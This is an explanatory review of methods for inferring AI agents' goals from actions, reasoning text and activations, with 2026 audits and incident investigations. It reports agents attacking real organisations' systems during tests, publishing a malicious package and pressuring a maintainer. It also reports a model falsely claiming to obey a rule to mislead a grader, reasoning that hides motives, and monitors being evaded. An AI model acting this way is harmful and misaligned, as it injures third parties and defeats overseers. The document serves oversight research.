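Training a model on thousands of invented documents creates a new model, whose goals may differ from the original's. Before the document training, the three models trained to please a particular party sided with that party in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in only 37% to 46%, though they still chose it about three times as often as either of the other parties.

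Højmark and colleagues reply that the documents contain no behaviour to imitate, and that the checks on models with known tendencies show the gap reflects something about the original model. They acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks. Their reply is stronger for the trend across checkpoints, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

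A later checkpoint might still make better use of the documents, and the late checkpoint did mention their content more often in its reasoning. When the researchers kept only runs where the model recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still grew. But on the ten evaluations they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, so it is a weak test.

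Planting a faulty test avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. Changing the instructions is less reliable. In the workplace experiments, researchers often wrote a goal into the model's instructions, so a model that acted on that goal may only have been following instructions. Its response is therefore weak evidence about any goal it had before.

### Whether the agent recognises the test

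A reward-seeking agent that suspects a test has a reason to do what the testers hope to see, so an incriminating response is stronger evidence than an innocent one. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid suspicion by keeping the beliefs they gave models out of the prompt. They scanned all their runs and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned. They are unsure whether this will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

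The researchers also had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model shows no grader gap, it may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

In the workplace experiments, Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they were probably in a test. Goal conflicts raised the odds of such remarks by up to a factor of two. A change meant to reveal a goal can therefore also make the model more suspicious, and the overseer has to separate the two effects. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this suspicion may limit how well their results apply to real use. An overseer can store these remarks and separately analyse the runs that contain them, but a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Faults that occur naturally in ordinary work are less likely to arouse suspicion, but the overseer can use them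 only if the log preserves them.

### Whether one conflict predicts another

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so they don't claim that a model that sides with the grader on coding tasks will do so everywhere. The second honesty evaluation partly addresses the worry that the result is specific to one scenario, because falsifying a report is a different act from breaking a promise. But the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also didn't test everything that might influence a model, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which might influence it more than the grader does.

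The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' workplaces produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Such revisions can bias comparisons between factors. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the researcher tuned everything else with the threat present. To prevent this, Järviniemi and colleagues tried each revision on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. They argue that this protects their comparisons between factors, but that the results may still not carry over to more natural settings.

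Some effects also varied between developers. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, so an overseer can't assume that a response measured in one model will appear in another.

Using several different conflicts between the same two goals can help distinguish a goal from a narrow habit. The company could plant a faulty test in one task and, in another, tell the agent that the grader prefers a layout the customer has asked it to avoid. An agent with only a habit of fitting its code to the tests would satisfy the faulty test but wouldn't use the grader's preferred layout, while an agent that wants the grade should do both.

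## What actions, reasoning text and activations reveal about a language model's goals

A language model leaves three kinds of evidence about its goals. Its actions are the commands it runs and the answers it gives. Its reasoning text is what it writes before it acts or answers. Its activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token, often thousands per layer across dozens of layers. In the coding example, an overseer might see the agent open the grading script, read its reasoning about how the grader might work, or find signs of a grader in its activations while it writes only about the code.

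To measure how much each kind of evidence reveals, researchers need models whose goals they already know. Some researchers state a goal in the prompt. Others train a goal or habit into a model, then ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

### Actions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as steering users towards emotional attachment or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, and could talk to it and write its system prompts. The agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and at least one was right in 35.5% of runs.

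The investigator reliably caught models that showed their behaviour in ordinary answers, such as one that flattered everybody. It rarely caught a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, because it would have had to pose as an Anthropic researcher to notice the difference.

The success rate rose to between 52% and 58% when a second model generated many varied inputs. Some inputs forced the target to start its answer with particular words, and others made it write the user's next message or continue raw text. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. These methods need only the model's output, which takes little space to store, but the overseer must be able to run the model many times.

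*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for causes of a model's behaviour. The software edits a prompt, samples 30 new responses and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one response. The original responses did not show this cause. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

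### Reasoning text

Reasoning text can reveal a motive that can't be determined from the actions alone, and it takes little space to store. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually reached its decision, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. If an agent has effectively already decided to fit its code to a faulty test, and then writes a justification that mentions the grade, the justification is unfaithful but would still alert an overseer. Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, for example when it is written in a shorthand that the overseer can't read.

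A model may also leave the important part of its reasoning out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that most evaluations don't distinguish models that need to write their reasoning down from models that merely tend to. A model that needs to write its reasoning down can't carry out its plan without recording it, but a tendency to do so could disappear with the next round of training.

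*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model left a motive out of its text entirely. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, so comparing its answers under the two prompts revealed the reward's influence.

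Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured such omissions systematically. They gave small models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the reasoning showed that the model had relied on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it. Then at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of its correct answers depend on the guess. If the monitor flags 60% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 0.60/0.75, or 80%. The score measures missed cases but doesn't penalize false alarms, and it is capped at 100%, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

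The models were looped, meaning that each token passes through the same layers several times. More loops allow more computation before the model writes anything. The table shows how doubling the number of loops affected Ouro-1.4B-Thinking when it was prompted to conceal what had determined its answer and the monitor read only its reasoning.

| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
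| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on these tasks also fell when the monitor read the model's actions along with its reasoning, so the actions didn't make up for what the reasoning omitted. On the other five tasks, the extra loops made little consistent difference to monitors of the reasoning. Looped models were no less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The models were very small and answered questions with a planted hint, so the results are better evidence that concealment is possible than of how often it happens in large agents.

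The trend in large models is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They also cite work showing that GPT-6 Astra can solve complex problems without writing any reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their software on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the full reasoning, including some where the reasoning was unfaithful.

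Such a decline leaves an overseer with weaker evidence whether or not the model mentions the grader. Suppose a grade-seeking agent mentions the grader in 40% of runs and an honest one in 2%. A mention multiplies the odds of grade-seeking by 20, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.61. If a newer grade-seeking model mentions the grader in only 5% of runs, a mention multiplies the odds by 2.5 and the absence of one by 0.97, which is almost no evidence.

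### Probes and what they locate

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a known fact from a model's activations. Running a trained probe takes very little compute, but researchers first have to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples.

Arghal and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments with the useless key, also trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it moved towards a goal square. Their best probe used activations from just before the model began to reason, and identified the contents of about 70% to 76% of squares. Its best guess of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

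The researchers worked out the best move on both the real map and the map they had decoded from the model, a comparison that the moves alone don't allow. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 58% were right on the decoded map. An agent still has a goal if it heads for where it believes the goal to be, so these errors seem to come more from poor information than from the lack of a goal. But some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance, so poor information probably explains fewer than 58% of the errors.

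What probes can recover also depends on when the activations are recorded. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe for the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were hard to recover both before and after reasoning. The best probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model uses it, researchers replace some activations with ones from another run and see whether the behaviour changes, a method called activation patching. Arghal and colleagues used activations from mazes in which they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the move. Replacing the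 activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the information, didn't change the moves. The probes therefore show that the information was present at those positions, but not that the model used it there.

### Changing a goal from the inside

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) got much clearer effects in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. Their main model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, worked through lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. The researchers looked for the next job in the output of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and found 122 heads that carried it.

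The researchers summed the outputs of these heads at one token, inserted the sum into a separate run of the same model, and prompted the model to describe the operation. The description matched the next operation about 60% of the time when the sum came from the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time when it came from three tokens before the model started the operation. When the researchers inserted the same sum into the model's run on a program in another language, the model carried out the operation in that language's syntax in up to 96% of cases. The sum evidently represented the operation separately from the syntax used to write it.

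The model kept rereading the task description and comparing it with the code so far, and didn't seem to carry this goal forward from token to token. When the researchers made a wider set of 250 heads read a different task description, the model switched to that description's next job about 94% of the time. An overseer therefore has reason to store the full text the model sees at every step. If the software drops the original instructions from a long conversation, the model may no longer be pursuing the goal in them.

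In both studies, the prompt contained the goal. An overseer worried about grade-seeking wants to find a goal that came from training, which is harder. When Sen Sharma and colleagues applied their method to prompts that only implied a rule through examples, it described the rule correctly 36% of the time on average across 39 tasks. They also tried it on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. When a user was fed up with their husband, the readout suggested drastic action before the model answered. Such a warning would be useful to an overseer, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and the readouts didn't always match what the model then wrote.

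### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The texts eventually preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires readable or true sentences. The researchers get readable ones by first training both copies on summaries that another model has written.

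In the odd-number experiment, the texts indicated that the model knew even numbers earned a reward and suspected it was being tested. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the texts captured something the model was using.

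They also describe a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The texts generated from its activations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading. An overseer who saw only the script would know that the line was false, but not whom it was meant to mislead.

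The method takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Investigators therefore describe only a sample of activations. To look for unspoken suspicions of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 tokens from each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such suspicions in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any. But on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the sampled activations showed suspicion less often than the model's words did, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

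Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over many tokens before describing them. In one of their tests, a model with a broken tool invents a result without disclosing that it did so. Averaging made the descriptions more likely to reveal the invention, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. In another test, averaging made the descriptions worse at revealing a secret word, because the signs of the word were concentrated at one point.

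### Invented content

The texts often contain false claims. A text about an activation from an article on Korean history might name a historical source that the article never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. In their models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and proposed a different training objective that limits the increase.

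Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones in a short final stage of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. This method can work only on claims that the other model can check against the transcript, which excludes claims about the trained model's goals.

Goal hypotheses often differ in a single claim, such as whether an agent edited the code to make it work or to make it pass the tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction can distinguish between accounts that similar. Reconstruction identified the true account of an activation in all 320 comparisons when the rival account described a different conversation. When the rival was a fluent copy of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, it identified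 the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The texts are therefore much better evidence of what a passage is about than of which of two similar explanations of it is correct.

Questions about causes seem especially hard. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and asked a judge to decide from the texts whether the mark had caused the model's error. Their improvements raised scores on most other tests but not this one. One explanation they consider is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

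### Audits of planted goals

Before AuditBench, Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, which included invented research papers about the graders' biases. In a different game that year, outputs alone weren't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

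Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the first game with AI agents as investigators. Agents were able to find the objective without training data, using only conversation with the model and texts produced from its activations. A typical successful agent noticed that the model put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described in the texts as a known bias of reward models. Other agents used an older tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into separate labelled features. They found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the reason for the habit. The texts helped agents connect odd habits to a motive, which distinguishes goal inference from listing behaviours, but didn't help them find more habits.

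Two details weaken this result. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an investigator who picked that layer would have missed the objective. The researchers also changed the earlier game's grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which probably favoured the new tool, though they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand.

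Tools that use activations did much worse in AuditBench. Their effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how thoroughly it had learned not to confess. The table shows the average change in success when the investigator had one of five such tools as well as chat.

| The model learned its behaviour from | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
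| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Models with example conversations and the stronger training were hard for everyone. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

An investigator can do worse with more evidence, which would never happen to an ideal Bayesian reader. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Two of the three reasons they give are that investigators often didn't use a tool that would have worked, and that some tools produced false leads. Investigators never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Altering the activations to make models more honest led many models to admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigators' success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

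The third reason is that investigators can see a clue without forming the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that only handled the specific test cases and presented it as a full solution, much like a grade-seeking agent. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool did help with a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. An overseer should therefore test a log together with the people or software that will read it, because even a field with a strong signal may not change their conclusions.

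### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

These audits may make activations look more useful than they will be in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models before and after narrow training of the kind researchers use to plant behaviours. The difference in activations over the first few tokens of random web text revealed the topic of the training. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

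In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in language models. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the results of four techniques for reading activations still varied widely with the training method. Quirks mixed into the model's normal later training, which is closer to how real quirks arise, were often among the hardest to read. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally even harder. All of the models had about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a goal that an agent plans around.

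Karvonen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave an AI predictor a transcript of behaviour that nobody had planted and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. The texts usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they described one as leading to the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

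They also looked at four published cases in which investigators had used natural language autoencoders to find the cause of a behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had presented the tool mainly as a source of hypotheses, so this result challenges even its most modest use.

But a goal acquired in training may be easier to detect than the behaviours in this study. Those were caused by features of the prompt, such as the names of a function's parameters, which a reader of the transcript could already see. A planted goal shows up in the activations as a concept that the context gives no reason to expect, like the grader in the Mythos Preview run. Grade-seeking that arose in ordinary training could show up in the same way, since the activations would represent a grader that the prompt doesn't mention.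 The study is therefore stronger evidence against using activations to explain particular choices than against using them to notice an unexpected concept. Nobody knows how often real goals leave such signs, because there is no independent record of what those goals are.

### What to save at run time

An overseer usually doesn't need to store activations. The model's weights and the tokens it has processed determine them, so anyone with both can recompute the activations later and apply tools that didn't exist when the model ran. Storing activations also takes much more space than storing tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, one layer's activation at one token is 2,880 numbers, which take up 5,760 bytes at two bytes each, about 1,400 times as much as the token itself.

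For the same reason, activations add no mutual information about the goal once the overseer has the exact tokens and the weights. They can still add usable information, in Xu and colleagues' sense. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It was more accurate when given texts derived from its own activations than when given the original passage. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the passage alone, so the passage already contained information that a stronger model could use.

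| Evidence | Can someone recompute it later? | What to save during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their results | Not reliably, since files, websites and tools change | Commands, tool outputs and the files involved |
| Reasoning text | No, because the model usually picks tokens partly at random | The full text |
| Activations | Yes, apart from small rounding differences | Every token the model processed, and the exact version of the model |
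| Responses to an edited situation | Yes, by running the model again | All of the above, the sampling settings, and a copy of the environment |

"Every token" includes hidden instructions, the markers that separate messages, and tool outputs that the user never saw. If the software shortens or summarises a long conversation, the log needs to include each version the model received. It also needs to include any direct changes to the activations during the run, such as those researchers make to steer a model. A product name isn't enough to identify the model, because a provider may update the model behind it.

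Small rounding differences can occasionally change a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that whether Opus 4.6 chose an odd or even number depended on numerical details of the computation, and they couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. An overseer could store the probability the model gave each token it chose, at a few bytes per token. Later investigators could then check whether their reconstruction of the run matches the original before they draw conclusions from it.

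A company that rents a model over the internet can save the text it sends and receives, but it can't recompute activations because only the developer has the weights. If the developer shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, an investigation after an incident will depend on whether the developer saved the original.

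## What the logs showed about motives in two incidents of 2026

Investigators of a real incident can't check their conclusions against a known goal, as researchers who plant one in a model can. In the summer of 2026, two teams had to explain why AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic investigated its own Claude models and could rerun them as often as it liked. Outside investigators studied OpenAI's agents using over a thousand transcripts, but had no access to the main model.

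### Anthropic's first explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents that it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target computer and find a secret piece of text, the flag. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it attacked a real organisation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity. Investigators therefore depended heavily on the test transcripts.

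In their reasoning text, the models often called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a different account. In it, Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

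The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The July explanation was that the model made an honest mistake, believing its targets were simulated, and would have stopped if it had known they were real. The model may instead have been reckless, so intent on the flag that it accepted any excuse to continue. Or it may have known the targets were real and written that they were simulated. The model could have written "this is a simulation" in all three cases, so that sentence does little to distinguish them.

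### What the model could recognise

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth action. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that its target would install it. Getting an account took over a thousand more actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.

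Anthropic first checked how the model had described the evidence in front of it. In its reasoning, the model clearly labeled a tool's output as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in 27%. The researchers then showed each output by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real.

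The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 1% and 79% overstates its bias, because the researchers asked the copies a question that nobody had asked the model during the run. The original prompt also said there was no internet access, so even a careful agent would have started out believing it was in a simulation.

That belief should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each output is twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by assuming that the simulation included whatever it encountered, so no output could count as evidence against a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors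 in the exercise.

At one point the model drew the right conclusion. It wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

### Questions to a paused run

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled the model's reply. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replies that its actions might affect real systems. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was published, although by then the model had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

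The replies also changed when the software summarized the conversation to save space. After the second summary, the share of replies acknowledging real effects rose from almost nothing to about 40%. An investigator who had the full history but not the summaries the model received couldn't have explained this.

The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read (27% of replies) than when it was asked an ordinary question (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

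These contradictions show that the model's statements are unreliable, but not which statement was true. Anthropic found that wording influenced the answers, and "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often led to different replies. A copy of the model also produces a new answer from the same text instead of remembering a motive, and the question may draw its attention to a risk that the model had ignored in the original run.

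### Restarting the run with edited evidence

Resampling gave a better test, because it measures the model's actions as well as its statements. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the malicious package and edited the preceding tool output. In some runs they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and in others they added signs of a fake one.

The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of restarts with no edit and in 88% with added signs that it was real. Yet it went on to act outside its test environment in about 45% of restarts, whether the edit added signs of a real system, added signs of a fake one, or was left out. The edits also made no clear difference to the model's actions at an earlier point, when it was only exploring.

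This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the honest-mistake explanation. If the model had continued only because it thought nobody real could be harmed, it should have stopped more often once it said the target might be real. In one restart, it wrote that the package index looked real, "or a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding anyway.

The model did change course when the researchers added a line saying that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet and not to a replica. It never continued with the original plan in these restarts, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. A model completely indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to change course. The results fit a model that avoids harming real targets when the evidence is unambiguous, but resolves any doubt in favour of finishing its task.

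Momentum may be part of the explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and its next decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Restarts in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This is a further reason for an overseer to store the full text that the model saw at each step.

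The method has two main weaknesses. Edited outputs can't perfectly imitate the original environment, and in longer restarts another Claude model had to invent the tools' outputs. Each restart also kept the earlier part of the transcript, so a copy may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing a transcript in which it had already done so.

To avoid that second problem, Anthropic built simulated exercises and ran models in them from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. A simulation therefore can't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known the people and systems were real.

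### A second team's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with the same model, Mythos 5, in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

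Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of that evaluation. As in the original incident, the model frequently said that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

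This second finding is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, although a model working on a task may not apply the answer it gives when asked directly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a test. That seems right, because the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions in both investigations.

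### Signs in the activations

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19%, the sentences indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, showed that words such as "probably" were slightly more active when the model called the environment simulated, at 11.6% of positions against 8.2% in a matched comparison.

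The researchers call this evidence weak. Natural language autoencoders invent details, and "real" and "simulated" accounts of the same web page differ in a single claim, a kind of difference these tools have handled poorly in tests. In one case, the sentences described a "real" payment page loading, which might mean a page on the real internet or just one that wasn't an error message. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the same measurement from a run that really was simulated.

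The tools also produced sentences about "building a justification for continuing" in 4% of the model's 2,430 reassuring answers to follow-up questions. But in those answers the model was arguing that its situation was harmless, so the sentences may only describe the text it was writing.

Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling seems more informative for this question, because the doubt is whether the model's statements explain its actions, and more statements from the same model can't settle that. The researchers also relied on AI graders to classify most of the outputs, and they have more confidence in comparisons between conditions, which resampling provides, than in any single percentage.

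### Similar actions with different explanations

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The researchers added a registration record showing that the company's website was years old, but this made no difference either. The model interacted with the site 69% of the time in the unedited restarts and 67% of the time with the record added.

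The test of realism did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour because it gave the model no new information; its reasoning text had already described the website as real. An overseer with only these numbers might conclude instead that Opus 4.7 had ignored evidence, as Mythos 5 had. When asked, Opus 4.7 described the website as real in 89% of replies, and 75% also included a statement that the model had permission.

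Changing the evidence about permission had a large effect. A notice on the website saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading of pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 was still careless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of restarts. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none. But an overseer would correct carelessness differently, by stating clearly which systems the agent may touch.

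In the third incident, an internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment shut the target down. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, concluded it was in a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

Resampling greatly weakened the conclusion, drawn from the transcript alone, that the model respects real targets once it recognises them. When restarted from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never did so when the company's details were replaced with fictional ones. The good outcome was therefore mostly luck, although the evidence that the company was real did make a difference.

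How worrying this is depends on whether the model's successive decisions were independent, which the researchers couldn't determine. If the model made a fresh decision every ten actions, with a 5.5% chance of stopping each time, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Single restarts of ten actions can't distinguish these possibilities, but longer ones could.

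The research model also abandoned the task in every restart where the target had just gone down and its instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. A fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times on its own initiative to end the task, but a software fault kept it running. It then broke into an outside system. A log that stored only successful commands would have omitted the failed attempts to end the task, which were the best evidence that this model had been willing to stop.

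### A monitor misled by the reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

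Like some of the investigators in AuditBench, the monitor did worse with more evidence. But removing reasoning text from every review would be a mistake, because the same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because of what that model wrote about the harm it had caused. The model's commands and their results didn't trigger a warning. An overseer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning text and examine any run where the two verdicts differ.

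### What remains open in the Claude cases

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but says Mythos 5 may not have been aware of its bias. The company found no clear evidence of deliberate dishonesty, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Habit is another possible explanation. Most training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were simulated. This behaviour became rarer during training, which counts against the idea that training directly rewarded it. Anthropic didn't find a definite cause.

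The transcripts also can't show whether the models' goal was the flag itself or a passing score, because in these exercises the same actions lead to both.

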